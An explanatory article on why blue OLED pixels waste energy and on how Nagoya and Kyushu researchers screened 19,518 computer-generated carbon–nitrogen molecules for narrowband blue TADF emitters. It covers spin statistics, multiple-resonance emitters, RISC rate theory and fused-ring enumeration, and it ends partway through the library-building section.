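# How Nagoya and Kyushu Researchers Used Machine Learning to Find Blue OLED Materials

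## What was reported, and why blue OLEDs waste energy

On 21 July 2026, *Angewandte Chemie International Edition* published online a paper by seven researchers from Nagoya and Kyushu universities in Japan. Masaya Hakai, Kazuhiro Fujimoto, Shigehiro Yamaguchi and Takeshi Yanai work at Nagoya and Takuma Yasuda at Kyushu; their co-authors are Jie Sun and Jun Hyeon Lee. The team combined quantum chemistry with machine learning to search 19,518 computer-generated molecules for new blue emitters for organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), in which thin layers of carbon-based molecules glow when current passes through them. Two candidates, Cz-PAH-1 and Cz-PAH-2, efficiently emitted blue light in a narrow range of wavelengths without boron, which many leading emitters of this kind contain and which can make them laborious to synthesise.

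The universities described the work in two press releases. The fuller one, Nagoya University's Japanese release *AI×量子化学で色純度の高い青色発光材料を発見* (2026), lists Fujimoto, Yasuda and Yanai as the corresponding authors. The first author, Hakai, is a doctoral student at Nagoya. The university's English release, *AI and quantum chemistry identify efficient blue OLED materials* (2026), describes the problem under the heading "Blue pixels waste energy". This waste matters because blue accounts for about half of the energy that the light-emitting part of an OLED display consumes, according to Forrest, Arneson and Zhao (2025) in *Perspective*.

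### From current to light

An OLED is a stack of organic films between two electrodes, at least one of them transparent. A voltage adds electrons to molecules at the cathode and removes electrons from molecules at the anode. Each removal leaves a positive charge called a hole. The extra electrons and the holes both move through the films by hopping between neighbouring molecules.

The charges cross transport layers a few tens of nanometres thick and meet in the emissive layer, which is typically about 50 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. There an electron and a hole bind into an exciton, an excited state in which one electron occupies a higher orbital than usual. When that electron drops back, the molecule can release the energy as a photon, whose colour depends on the size of the energy drop.

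Whether the molecule releases a photon depends on spin. The electron and the hole each have a spin of one half, which can point up or down, and together they have four possible spin states. Three of these, called the triplet states, have a total spin of 1: both up, both down, and an equal mixture of up-down and down-up in which the two parts add. In the fourth, the singlet, the two parts of the mixture subtract and the total spin is zero. Charges arrive from the electrodes with random spins, so all four states are equally likely, and an OLED makes one singlet exciton for every three triplets.

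A typical organic molecule in its ground state is a singlet, with all its electrons paired. A singlet exciton can therefore fall to the ground state without changing spin, and does so within nanoseconds by emitting light, which is ordinary fluorescence. A triplet exciton has to flip a spin, and in a molecule built only from light atoms this is so slow that the energy nearly always escapes as heat first. Triplets make up three quarters of the excitons, and making the emitter fluoresce more efficiently does not recover their energy.

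Marques Dos Santos, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The Golden Age of Thermally Activated Delayed Fluorescence Materials*, a long review of the field, put the bookkeeping into one formula:

EQE = γ × β × Φ × χ

The external quantum efficiency (EQE) is the number of photons that leave the device divided by the number of electrons injected. If 1,000 electrons go in and 200 photons come out, the EQE is 20%. On the right-hand side, γ is the fraction of charges that pair up into excitons (close to 1 in a good device), and β is the fraction of excitons that are able to emit. Φ is the photoluminescence quantum yield (PLQY), the number of photons a material emits divided by the number it absorbs. Researchers measure it by shining light on the material, and a film that absorbs 100 photons and emits 90 has a PLQY of 90%. The last term, χ, is the fraction of the light produced that gets out of the device.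 For a flat glass device whose emitter molecules point in random directions, χ is 20–30%, because the glass and the films trap the rest.

The product of the first three terms is the internal quantum efficiency, the number of photons made inside the device per electron injected. For a perfect fluorescent emitter, γ = 1, Φ = 1 and β = 0.25, which limits the internal efficiency to 25%. With outcoupling of 20–30%, the EQE is 5–7.5%. According to Marques Dos Santos and colleagues, early fluorescent devices reached at most around 5%, and the first OLED to run at a modest voltage, which Tang and VanSlyke built at Kodak in 1987, reached about 1%.

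PLQY measures Φ, and even a high value gives little information about β. Light initially creates singlets, so a material can emit nearly one photon for each one it absorbs and still waste three quarters of the excitons that a current creates in it.

A reported EQE can also be misleading because papers usually quote the maximum, which an OLED tends to reach when it is barely on, often below 1 candela per square metre. At that level, a panel a metre square gives about as much light as one candle, while a display needs hundreds of candelas per square metre. Marques Dos Santos and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the EQE at 100 and 1,000 candelas per square metre as well. Forrest and colleagues complain that some published efficiencies were measured at light levels below the detector's noise floor.

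### Recovering the triplets

The oldest successful remedy puts a heavy metal atom, usually iridium or platinum, at the centre of the emitter. Near a heavy nucleus, an electron's spin couples strongly to its orbital motion, which mixes singlet and triplet character and relaxes the rule against spin flips. Singlets then convert into triplets, and the triplets emit light. This process, called phosphorescence, can bring the internal efficiency close to 100%. Baldo and colleagues used it to exceed the 5% limit in 1998, and it now produces the red and green light in most OLED displays.

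Triplet-triplet annihilation needs no metal. When two triplets collide, one molecule can drop to its ground state and pass its energy to the other, which rises to the singlet state and fluoresces. Of 100 excitons, 25 begin as singlets. The other 75 can yield at most 37.5 more, because each new singlet requires two triplets, so the maximum singlet yield is 62.5%.

Thermally activated delayed fluorescence (TADF), the mechanism the Nagoya and Kyushu team sought, lifts triplets into the singlet state one at a time. A triplet normally has less energy than a singlet, by an amount written ΔEST. If this gap is small enough, the molecule's thermal motion at room temperature can supply the difference and turn the triplet into a singlet. Chemists call this step reverse intersystem crossing (RISC). The new singlet then fluoresces as usual, but later, which is why the fluorescence is called "delayed".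 In principle, every exciton ends up as a singlet, so the internal efficiency can again reach 100%, now without iridium.

The rate of crossing falls off roughly as exp(−ΔEST/kT), where kT, the scale of thermal energy, is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. A gap of 0.1 eV cuts the rate by a factor of about 50. At 0.2 eV, which Marques Dos Santos and colleagues give as the usual rule-of-thumb threshold, the factor is about 2,400. At 0.5 eV it is around 280 million, so the energy is much more likely to be lost as heat. The rate also depends on how strongly the two states couple, and their review includes molecules with fairly large gaps that still cross quickly, so ΔEST is a good but imperfect guide to TADF. It is also hard to calculate accurately. In Kyushu University's *A new model to accurately develop better OLEDs* (2025), the chemist Youichi Tsuchiya explains that the simplifying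 assumptions that make the calculations practical also make them disagree with experiment.

The gap comes from the exchange interaction, a quantum effect that makes two electrons with parallel spins slightly lower in energy than two with opposed spins. In the simplest picture, the gap, ΔEST, is twice the exchange energy, which grows with the overlap between the orbitals the electron leaves and enters. Separating those orbitals shrinks the gap, but the molecule needs the same overlap to emit strongly. A molecule with completely separated orbitals therefore converts triplets very well but emits little light.

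The idea long predates its use in displays. Perrin described the slow glow of the dye eosin in 1929. Chihaya Adachi's group reported the first all-organic TADF OLEDs in 2011, with an EQE of only 5.3%, and reached 19.1% with a green emitter a year later. Research in the field then grew rapidly.

### What blue pixels use today

The English release gives 25% as the cap for "conventional fluorescent blue pixels", against nearly 100% for phosphorescent ones. The 25% cap is right for plain fluorescence but probably wrong for the blue pixels in phones and televisions, because most of those recover some of their triplets by annihilation. Stavrou, Madayanad Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Emission and Absorption Tuning in TADF B,N-Doped Heptacenes*, write that commercial displays use triplet-triplet annihilation emitters for blue and put the present cap at 62.5%. Marques Dos Santos and colleagues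 also write that blue subpixels typically contain annihilation materials.

Other accounts simply call the blue material fluorescent. Tom's Guide's *Are we on the verge of a TV breakthrough?* describes LG's C5 television as combining phosphorescent red and green with fluorescent blue, and Samsung's S95F as using only blue fluorescent material, with quantum dots to make the other colours. These accounts are consistent, because an annihilation emitter is also fluorescent, since it emits light from the singlet state. But the shared label makes it easy to apply the 25% figure to both annihilation emitters and other fluorescent emitters.

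A TADF material that harvested every triplet would give four times as much light for the same current as a material at the 25% ceiling, but only 1.6 times as much as one at the 62.5% ceiling. At 1.6 times, it could produce the same light with about three-eighths less current. Real annihilation materials fall somewhat short of their 62.5% ceiling, so the true gain should be more than 1.6 times, though far less than four.

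Manufacturers have meanwhile been trying to use phosphorescence for blue. In May 2025 LG Display announced that it had verified a hybrid panel on a production line, with a blue fluorescent layer underneath a blue phosphorescent one. Asia Business Daily's *LG Display Becomes First in the World to Successfully Verify Commercialization* puts the power saving at about 15%. In November 2026 the Chinese panel maker TCL CSOT showed a 6.36-inch phone display at its own conference in Wuhan and called it the first with blue phosphorescence. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *TCL华星展示全球首款PSF蓝磷光OLED手机屏* (2026), reports the company's figure of 30% less power at equal brightness. The label is not quite accurate, because the display uses phosphor-sensitised fluorescence, in which a sensitiser collects the triplets and transfers their energy to a fluorescent molecule that emits the blue light. Any new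 TADF emitter now has to compete with these hybrids as well as with the older annihilation pixel.

### Why blue light damages its own source

Phosphorescence works well for red and green OLEDs, and researchers made a blue version in 2001. It wore out too quickly, partly because blue light carries more energy than red or green.

A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. Red light at 620 nanometres carries 2.0 eV, green at 520 about 2.4 eV, and blue at 460 about 2.7 eV. An emitter must hold at least that much energy to emit the photon. The chemical bonds in OLED materials typically take between 3.5 and 5 eV to break, so one blue exciton would not usually break one. Bonds between a metal and the groups around it are more vulnerable, and Stavrou and colleagues note that blue photon energies are close to the energy needed to break them. *Blue Organic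 Light-Emitting Diodes with External Quantum Efficiencies over 20%* (2026) also attributes the instability of phosphorescent emitters to bond cleavage. The paper's alternative is europium, which emits through a transition inside the metal atom that has little to do with the molecule's bonds.

Weak bonds cannot be the full explanation, though, because fluorescent blue pixels also contain fragile bonds and last long enough to sell. Forrest and colleagues credit the rest of the explanation to 2008 work by Giebink and others. Triplets in a phosphorescent device last several microseconds, long enough to accumulate and collide with one another or with stray charges. Such a collision can put the energy of both partners onto one molecule. In blue devices, that energy can reach 6 eV, which is enough to break any bond in the film.

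Green ought to suffer as well, since two green excitons add up to nearly 5 eV, yet green phosphorescent pixels last a very long time. Forrest and colleagues explain the contrast with Rudolph Marcus's theory of chemical reactions, in which a device's lifetime varies roughly as

exp[A(E* − E)²/kT]

where E is the triplet energy, E* is the triplet energy at which the barrier to breaking the molecule disappears, and A depends on the molecule's structure. The square makes the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that E* were 3.0 eV. Moving from a green triplet at 2.4 eV to a blue one at 2.6 eV would cut the squared term from 0.36 to 0.16, and because that term sits in an exponent the lifetime would collapse. The theory fits the measured lifetimes of green and blue iridium emitters, which a simpler model with a linear dependence on energy does not. Forrest owns shares in Universal Display, a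 company that develops phosphorescent materials, and so has an interest in the remedies that the article goes on to recommend. The diagnosis, if anything, is bad news for his side.

This is a problem for TADF too. A TADF emitter needs a triplet energy just below its singlet energy, so the triplets in a blue emitter have almost the full energy of a blue photon, and they must last until heat converts them to singlets. An annihilation material can work with triplets that have little more than half the singlet's energy, which is probably part of why it withstands collisions between them. The 2025 paper *Pure-blue single-layer organic light-emitting diodes based on trap-free hyperfluorescence* describes the stability of blue TADF devices as still relatively poor. Converting triplets to singlets quickly helps because it leaves the triplets less time to collide with anything.

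### Colour, and the light that filters throw away

Blue pixels lose energy through impure colour as well as through triplets. Every molecule emits light over a range of wavelengths, usually measured by the full width at half maximum (FWHM), the width of the emission spectrum at half its peak height. If the light is strongest at 460 nanometres and falls to half that strength at 450 and 470, the FWHM is 20 nanometres. A smaller FWHM means a purer colour.

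Display engineers specify colour with two coordinates, x and y, from the International Commission on Illumination's 1931 system. The system describes any light by three values, X, Y and Z, which correspond loosely to red, green and blue. Dividing X and Y by the sum of all three gives x and y, so light with values of 13.1, 4.6 and 82.3 has the coordinates (0.131, 0.046). On a chart of these coordinates, white sits near (0.33, 0.33), and purer colours lie closer to the edge.

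Those numbers are the blue primary of Rec. 2020, the colour standard for ultra-high-definition video. The older sRGB standard has its blue at (0.15, 0.06). Few emitters reach the Rec. 2020 point unaided, though the two points look close together. Stavrou and colleagues explain that commercial displays reach it with absorbing filters or with microcavities, which are mirrored structures that favour one wavelength. They say both methods reduce efficiency because the unwanted part of the spectrum never becomes useful light.

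TADF emitters of the classic design, with an electron-donating part twisted against an electron-accepting part, have broad spectra, 70 to 100 nanometres wide. The Japanese release reports widths of 17 to 19 nanometres for the two new molecules, which belong to a family of rigid, flat-ringed compounds. A broad spectrum also makes the durability problem worse. Its short-wavelength edge is much higher in energy than its peak, so a broad deep-blue emitter needs excited states that approach or even pass 3 eV, and the host material around it needs a triplet higher still. Stavrou and colleagues call suitable hosts exceedingly rare. A narrow emitter can produce the same blue from a lower excited state.

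## How a rigid molecule gives narrow blue light, with and without boron

### Why most organic emitters have broad spectra

An organic emitter typically has a spectrum more than 40 nanometres wide, according to Kyoto University's press release *半値幅 5 nm に迫る超狭帯域発光を示す分子を開発* (2026). The width comes from the movement of atoms. When an electron jumps to a higher orbital, some bonds weaken and lengthen, others strengthen and shorten, and any rings that can turn settle at new angles.

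The molecule emits light from this relaxed shape. Emission is too fast for the atoms to move, so the molecule reaches its ground state still in the shape of the excited state, and the mismatch makes it vibrate. The vibration takes energy that the photon would otherwise carry.

Vibrational energy comes in fixed steps, and a photon may lose none, one or several. If a given vibration takes S steps on average (S is its Huang–Rhys factor), the share of photons that lose exactly n steps is, at low temperature,

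e^(−S) × S^n / n!

For S = 1, 37% of the photons lose nothing, 37% lose one step and 18% lose two. For S = 0.1, 90% lose nothing. In a carbon ring, one step of bond stretching takes roughly 0.17 eV, so a molecule with its main peak at 450 nanometres has a second near 480, which shifts the blue towards green. A slow twist of a whole ring may take only 0.01 eV, less than 2 nanometres of wavelength, and its steps blur into one wide band. The reorganisation energy, λ, is the energy a molecule loses as it settles into its new shape. It is the sum, over all the vibrations, of each one's S multiplied by the size of its step.

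The obvious remedy is to stop the rings from turning. *Unraveling emission narrowing pathways in N-embedded polyaromatic systems via sequential π-interlocking* (Khan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes four molecules made from the same parts, two nitrogen atoms and six benzene rings, each with its rings locked together more tightly than the last. The spectrum narrowed from 58 nanometres to 47, 38 and then 24. The PLQY also rose, from 62% to about 92%, because a molecule that vibrates less loses less energy as heat. In the paper's calculations, the average displacement of the atoms between the ground and excited states fell from 2.23 ångströms to 0.19.

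Their calculated reorganisation energies are less believable. The calculation gives 275 and 57 eV for the two most flexible molecules, but a few electronvolts are enough to break a bond. The figures are probably this high because the method treats every vibration as an ideal spring, which is a poor description of a ring that swings through a large angle. The measured emission widths do not depend on these calculations.

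Rigidity alone does not guarantee a narrow spectrum. Khan and colleagues point out that anthracene and perylene, whose rings share edges and cannot twist, have broad spectra with several vibrational peaks. Their bonds still change length when the electron jumps. A much narrower spectrum requires a jump that hardly changes those lengths.

### Orbitals on alternating atoms

In 2016, Takuji Hatakeyama, then at Kwansei Gakuin University and now at Kyoto, and his colleagues published a way to get narrow blue light from a rigid molecule. Their molecule, DABNA-1, is a framework of benzene rings around one boron atom and two nitrogen atoms. They called the principle multiple resonance.

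Exciting the molecule moves an electron from the highest occupied molecular orbital (HOMO) to the lowest unoccupied one (LUMO). Carbon has four outer electrons, boron three and nitrogen five. In a flat ring system, nitrogen therefore has a pair of electrons to share, while boron has an empty orbital that draws electrons in.

In DABNA-1, one benzene ring has boron on carbon 1 and nitrogen on carbons 2 and 6. Each nitrogen pushes electrons onto the carbons on either side of its own and the one opposite, which for both nitrogens are carbons 1, 3 and 5. Boron draws electrons from the carbons in the same positions relative to its own, which are 2, 4 and 6. The two effects reinforce each other, so the HOMO gathers on the nitrogens and the odd-numbered carbons, and the LUMO on the boron and the even-numbered ones. A nitrogen on carbon 3 would instead push electrons onto the carbons that boron draws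 them from, and this alternating pattern would be lost.

*Theoretical insights into site-specific heavy-atom effects on MR-TADF emitters* attributes the reduced ΔEST to the small overlap between the two orbitals, which are on different atoms. Classic twisted TADF emitters also separate their orbitals, but this gives them a broad spectrum. In DABNA-1, the orbitals are only one bond apart and the framework stays rigid. The molecule still emits strongly, with a PLQY of 88%.

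The same arrangement also keeps the bonds from changing much. In an ordinary aromatic molecule, electrons in the HOMO are concentrated between certain pairs of atoms, holding them together, while electrons in the LUMO are concentrated between different pairs. The jump therefore lengthens some bonds and shortens others. In a multiple-resonance molecule, both orbitals sit mostly on the atoms, so the jump moves charge from atoms to their neighbours. The bonds keep nearly the same strength, and the jump causes little stretching vibration. JST's *Kyoto University developing ultra-narrowband emitting organic LEDs* (2026) describes the effect similarly. DABNA-1's spectrum is 22 nanometres wide in toluene, and Kyoto University reports that commercial phone and television displays already widely use its derivatives.

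The narrowest emission so far comes from m-CzB10-Mes, a molecule that Masashi Mamada, Hatakeyama and colleagues reported in *Science* in June 2026. It joins several multiple-resonance units into a ladder with ten boron atoms. The excitation spreads along the whole ladder, so each bond should undergo only a small part of the change. The spectrum is 6.9 nanometres wide in toluene and 5.5 in a less polar solvent. In an OLED it widens to about 10, because neighbouring molecules disturb one another.

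The molecule also recovers triplets quickly. Its delayed fluorescence has a lifetime of a microsecond or less, as short as that of good donor–acceptor emitters. Chemists had previously seen a trade-off between narrow emission and fast TADF. The group added the boron atoms with a yield of over 99%, so adding boron is not always laborious.

### How fast a triplet can cross

The exponential dependence on ΔEST is only one part of the RISC rate. Pizza, Capobianco and Troisi (2025), in *The Importance of High-Frequency Modes in the Prediction of RISC Rates*, use a fuller expression. Approximately,

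k_RISC ≈ (2π/ħ) × V² × F × exp(−ΔEST/kT)

Here V is the spin–orbit coupling, which is how strongly an electron's spin is linked to its orbital motion. F measures how well the vibrations of the two states match, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Everything before the exponential is the rate of crossing from the singlet to the lower-energy triplet.

In DABNA-1 the measured downhill rate is 4.5 million crossings per second. Keeping that rate fixed and changing only the gap gives the following at room temperature:

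| ΔEST | exp(−ΔEST/kT) | RISC rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 eV | 1/7 | 640,000 per second | 1.6 microseconds |
| 0.1 eV | 1/49 | 92,000 per second | 11 microseconds |
| 0.2 eV | 1/2,400 | 1,900 per second | 530 microseconds |

A triplet that waits 530 microseconds has over 300 times as long to collide with something as one that waits 1.6.

DABNA-1's measured RISC rate is about 10,000 per second. *Quantitative prediction of rate constants and its application to organic emitters* gives the molecule's gap as 0.15 to 0.2 eV, for which the formula predicts rates from 13,000 per second down to 1,900. An uncertainty of 0.05 eV, which is small for quantum chemistry, therefore changes the predicted rate sevenfold. Most later multiple-resonance emitters have RISC rates of 10,000 to 100,000 per second, which is still slow enough to reduce efficiency at high brightness.

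The other difficulty is that the coupling, V, is small. A spin can flip more easily if the electron's orbital motion changes at the same time. In DABNA-1, the lowest singlet and the lowest triplet (T1) both involve an electron jumping from HOMO to LUMO, so crossing between them barely changes the orbital motion. In *Comprehensive understanding of multiple resonance thermally activated delayed fluorescence through quantum chemistry*, Shizu and Kaji (2022) calculated a coupling of just 0.06 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy) and a direct RISC rate of 2.5 per second, about 4,000 times too slow.

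They proposed that the molecule reaches the singlet through the second triplet, T2, which involves different orbitals and has a coupling to the singlet of 1.52 cm⁻¹. Because the rate depends on the square of this coupling, crossing from T2 is about 640 times faster than crossing directly from T1, other things being equal. In their calculation, T2 has almost exactly the same energy as the singlet, so heat can lift the molecule from T1 to T2, mostly through a bending vibration, and the spin flips from there. They calculated 1,700 crossings per second by this route, and 19,000 after correcting the energy of T1 by 0.06 eV to agree with experiment.

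### What vibrations and higher triplets add

Four of the seven researchers on the 2026 study had already worked on this problem. Hagai, Inai and colleagues (2024), in *Extended theoretical modeling of reverse intersystem crossing for thermally activated delayed fluorescence*, derived a rate formula specifically for multiple-resonance emitters. (Masaya Hagai's name is spelled Masaya Hakai in the 2026 study.) The formula combines two effects that earlier theories had treated separately.

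One is the effect of vibrations on V. The spin–orbit coupling of a rigid, symmetrical molecule can be almost zero in its resting shape, but each vibration distorts the molecule slightly and produces some coupling, positive on one swing and negative on the other. The coupling averages to nearly zero, but the rate depends on its square, which is positive on both swings and so doesn't cancel.

The other effect comes from the higher triplets. T1 mixes with T2, T3 and T4 as the molecule vibrates, and these higher triplets may couple to the singlet much more strongly than T1 does.

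Nagoya University's *次世代有機 EL 発光材料の発光効率の増幅効果を新理論から発見！* (2024) describes the tests, in which the team calculated RISC rates for four known boron-containing blue emitters: ν-DABNA, BOBO-Z, BOBS-Z and BSBS-Z. The team then repeated the calculation without the vibrational effect, the higher triplets, or both, and also with the older Marcus theory. The full formula agreed best with experiment, and its rates were at least about 1,000 times those from Marcus theory. In ν-DABNA and BOBO-Z, the triplets from T1 to T4 all contributed. In BOBS-Z and BSBS-Z, most of the crossing went directly from T1, helped by vibrations.

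The calculated and measured RISC rates agree partly because the calculation used the measurements. The team estimated each molecule's ΔEST by fitting its new formula to the way the measured rate changed with temperature, and then used that gap to calculate the rate. This is a reasonable way to interpret an experiment, but it requires a molecule that someone has already made and measured, so it cannot help to rank thousands of candidates that exist only in a computer.

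The comparison with Marcus theory is more useful for a search, because chemists use that theory routinely. In it, the crossing has to climb a barrier of

(ΔEST + λ)² / 4λ

Suppose the gap is 0.2 eV. If λ is also 0.2 eV, the barrier is 0.2 eV. If λ is only 0.04 eV, as it may be in a rigid molecule, the barrier is 0.36 eV, and the extra 0.16 eV slows the crossing by a factor of about 500. Marcus theory therefore predicts slower crossing in the stiff molecules that emit narrow light. But real vibrations obey quantum mechanics, so the molecule can cross without climbing the whole barrier.

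Nagoya University reports the same pattern across 121 published multiple-resonance emitters. Marcus theory underestimated the rate when λ was small and the gap fairly large. It did well elsewhere only because its overestimates offset the effects it left out. Simple expressions can work for the more flexible donor–acceptor molecules. Aizawa, Harabuchi and colleagues (2020) used them in *Kinetic prediction of reverse intersystem crossing in organic donor–acceptor molecules* to reproduce measured rates that spanned five orders of magnitude.

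The Nagoya theory seems fairly secure on the importance of vibrations in DABNA-1, but not on the importance of the higher triplet T2. A later calculation by another group supports the first claim more than the second. In *Beyond the three-state picture*, He and Escudero (2026) allowed vibrations to alter the coupling and calculated a direct rate from T1 of 24,000 per second, compared with Shizu and Kaji's 2.5 and a measured 9,900. With a direct rate that high, the detour through T2 is unnecessary. Their calculation also puts T2 about 0.54 eV above the singlet, where Shizu and Kaji had the two almost level. When He and Escudero added T2 to their model anyway, the calculated lifetime of the delayed light fell from 41 microseconds to 2.3, further from the measured 94. Experiments cannot easily settle the matter, because they measure too few quantities to determine all the rates.

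For these reasons, ΔEST gives only limited information about an untested molecule. Pizza and colleagues compared molecules after setting the gap and the reorganisation energy of each to 0.1 eV and removing differences in V. The rates of three selected molecules still varied almost eightfold because the molecules vibrate differently. The 2026 search shortlisted blue candidates by their predicted gap, according to the Japanese release from 名古屋大学 (Nagoya University), which mentions no calculation of RISC rates.

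### Nitrogen without boron

In DiKTa, another emitter that He and Escudero studied, carbonyl groups (a carbon atom doubly bonded to oxygen) pull electrons into the LUMO in place of boron. DiKTa has a measured gap of 0.18 eV, the same as that of DOBNA, a comparable molecule with boron, and shows clear TADF. But its PLQY in toluene is only 26%. He and Escudero attribute the loss largely to triplets that decay without emitting.

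The Cz-PAH family contains only carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. Emitters of this kind start from carbazole, a five-membered ring containing nitrogen, with a benzene ring fused to either side. When a third benzene ring is attached to the nitrogen and bonded back to the framework, it forms indolocarbazole, a rigid unit with nitrogen at the centre of three benzene rings. The nitrogen pushes electrons onto some carbons and leaves their neighbours relatively electron-poor. The HOMO and LUMO are therefore concentrated on different carbons, as in DABNA-1, but without boron to strengthen the pattern.

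Jun Yeob Lee's group at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea introduced emitters based on this effect in 2021. Moon, Han and Lee write in *Design of Condensed Molecular Structures for MR-TADF with High Efficiency* that indolocarbazoles have narrow spectra at shorter wavelengths than boron emitters, but also a larger gap and slower RISC.

Diindolocarbazoles, which fuse two of these units, show the trade-off most clearly. In *Excited-State Engineering toward Accelerated Reverse Intersystem Crossing in Diindolocarbazole-Embedded Multiple-Resonance Emitters*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe spectra no more than 14 nanometres wide and a mild, high-yield synthesis. However, the gaps generally exceed 0.29 eV, and triplets cross at a rate of only a few hundred per second. OLEDs made from them have typically had an EQE below 5%, about what an emitter that wastes its triplets would give.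 Earlier attempts to improve the framework had reduced the gap only to 0.26 or 0.27 eV.

Wang and colleagues attached an electron-accepting group to the edge. A weak acceptor gave a molecule with a spectrum 18 nanometres wide and a measured gap of 0.33 eV. A strong acceptor reduced the gap to 0.25 eV, raised the RISC rate to 11,000 per second and gave an EQE of 14.4%. But the electron then moved from the core to the attached group, much as in a classic donor–acceptor emitter, and the spectrum widened to 44 nanometres. The y coordinate of the colour rose from 0.03 to 0.10, well above the 0.046 for Rec. 2020 blue.

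Putting boron back largely avoids this problem. Moon and colleagues fused an indolocarbazole unit into a boron framework and obtained two emitters with gaps of 0.15 and 0.17 eV. The better device reached an EQE of 31.0% with a spectrum about 25 nanometres wide. But its triplets crossed at a rate of only about 25,000 per second, and its EQE fell to 19.3% at 100 candelas per square metre.

### An efficient emitter without TADF

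A boron-free emitter can produce narrow blue light fairly efficiently without a small gap. In *High-performance narrowband blue electroluminescence with EQE approaching 20%*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) extended an indolocarbazole core with carbazole units to make two molecules, 4CzmICz and 4CzpICz, which differ in the relative positions of their nitrogen atoms. In an OLED, 4CzpICz emitted at 468 nanometres with a width of 29 nanometres and an EQE of 19.5%. 4CzmICz emitted a deeper blue at 424 nanometres, but its EQE was only 5.7%.

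The calculated gap of 4CzpICz is 0.765 eV. Eng and Penfold (2021), in *Open questions on the photophysics of thermally activated delayed fluorescence*, put the upper limit for observable TADF at 0.5 eV. By the formula above, a gap of 0.765 eV slows the uphill crossing by a factor of nearly ten trillion. The measurements are consistent with this. The light from 4CzpICz faded within nanoseconds, and warming did not strengthen it as it should strengthen delayed fluorescence.

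Yet 19.5% is far too high for a material that uses only singlets. The film's PLQY was 98.6%, so if a quarter of the light escaped from the device, about 79% of the excitons must have emitted. One quarter is an assumption, and more light can escape when flat molecules lie parallel to the glass. If 32% escaped, the share of excitons would fall to about 62%, which triplet-triplet annihilation could explain. To rule that out, Li and colleagues relied on other evidence, including how the emission responded to a magnetic field.

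Li and colleagues propose that triplets cross to the singlet while they are still highly excited. In their calculation, the fifth triplet, T5, lies only 0.013 eV from the singlet, so an exciton that starts there could cross without heat. But a high triplet usually drops to T1 almost at once. For DABNA-1, Shizu and Kaji calculated that T2 drops to T1 at a rate of more than 100 billion per second and crosses to the singlet at 290 million per second. The coupling between T5 and the singlet in 4CzpICz is about seven times weaker than the coupling that gave that crossing rate, which on a rough comparison makes the crossing some 50 times slower. Li and colleagues argue that the wide energy gap below the high triplets slows the drop, but the gap would have to slow it enormously, and they did not measure the drop's rate. The device evidently recovers some triplets, but it is not yet clear how.

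When Li and colleagues added a sensitiser made from two mixed host materials, the EQE of the 4CzpICz device rose to 25.0% and the emission width stayed at 29 nanometres. Wang and colleagues consider some broadening and energy loss unavoidable with TADF sensitisers, so the unchanged width is a good result. The colour was still some way from the standard, with a y coordinate of 0.123. In a lifetime test without the sensitiser, a 4CzpICz device starting at 1,000 candelas per square metre lost a tenth of its brightness in 5.8 hours.

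An emitter that recovered its own triplets by TADF would not need the sensitiser or the disputed high-triplet route. Nagoya University's Japanese release defines the team's task as finding a new Cz-PAH framework that combines a narrow spectrum with a singlet-triplet gap small enough for TADF. Nitrogen alone would have to separate the HOMO and LUMO almost as well as boron and nitrogen do together. It would have to do this inside the rigid framework, because a strong acceptor on the edge widens the spectrum. Researchers could learn only a limited amount from existing indolocarbazoles about where to put the rings and nitrogen atoms. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a clear design principle for keeping indolocarbazole emission narrow.

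## Building a library of 19,518 candidate molecules

The Nagoya and Kyushu team had so little to guide them that they had a computer generate the possible frameworks first and chose among them later. According to the Japanese release from 名古屋大学 (Nagoya University), each candidate joins 13 five- and six-membered rings into one aromatic framework that contains only carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, and at least one carbazole unit. It must also be possible to draw the molecule's chemical bonds without contradiction. The team found 19,518 such molecules.

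The university calls the generator the team's own method but doesn't describe the algorithm. Neither release explains why the team chose 13 rings or how many nitrogen atoms a molecule could have. But chemists have enumerated fused-ring molecules for decades, and their published methods show how such a generator can work.

### Adding one ring at a time

The simplest method treats each benzene ring as a hexagonal tile on a honeycomb grid. Tan used it in *Towards a Solution of the Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbon* to list molecules that might absorb starlight in interstellar clouds. The program takes every arrangement of, say, nine tiles and adds a tenth in each free position beside them.

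This produces the same shape many times, so the program removes duplicates. It applies the grid's six rotations and six reflections to each new shape. If any of the twelve results matches a shape already on the list, regardless of position on the grid, the program discards the new shape.

Two tiles side by side represent naphthalene. A third tile can go in any of the eight positions around them, but these give only three different shapes. A tile at either end of the row makes anthracene, whose three rings form a straight line. A tile in any of four other positions makes phenanthrene, whose rings form a bent line. The last two positions touch both tiles, and a tile in either makes a compact triangle, the skeleton of phenalene.

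### Pairing the carbon atoms

Some of these shapes do not correspond to stable molecules. In a flat aromatic framework, each carbon forms single bonds to three neighbours and has one electron left over. It shares that electron with one neighbouring carbon, turning their single bond into a double bond. In a valid structure, called a Kekulé structure, every carbon has exactly one such partner.

Anthracene and phenanthrene each have 14 carbons, which form seven pairs. The phenalene skeleton has 13, so one carbon has no partner. The flat molecule with this skeleton, phenalenyl, is a radical, with an unpaired electron that makes it highly reactive. (Phenalene itself avoids the problem by adding a hydrogen to one carbon, which takes that carbon out of the aromatic system.)

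A hexagonal framework needs an even number of carbons for all of them to pair up in double bonds, but an even number isn't enough. If we colour the atoms black and white so that every bond joins a black atom to a white one, each double bond uses one atom of each colour, so there must be equal numbers of both. Triangulene, a triangle of six hexagons, has 22 carbons, but 12 are one colour and 10 the other, which leaves two without partners. Clar's goblet, an 11-ring framework, has 19 of each colour and still has no complete pairing. A program therefore has to search for a complete pairing instead of only counting atoms.

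Chakraborty, Kayastha and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *The Chemical Space of B, N-substituted Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbons*, applied this test to frameworks of up to six hexagons and quoted earlier counts for up to ten. Next to Tan's totals, their figures show how many shapes fail:

| Hexagons | Arrangements | Arrangements with every carbon paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 82 | 52 |
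| 8 | 1,448 | 807 |
| 10 | 30,490 | 16,025 |

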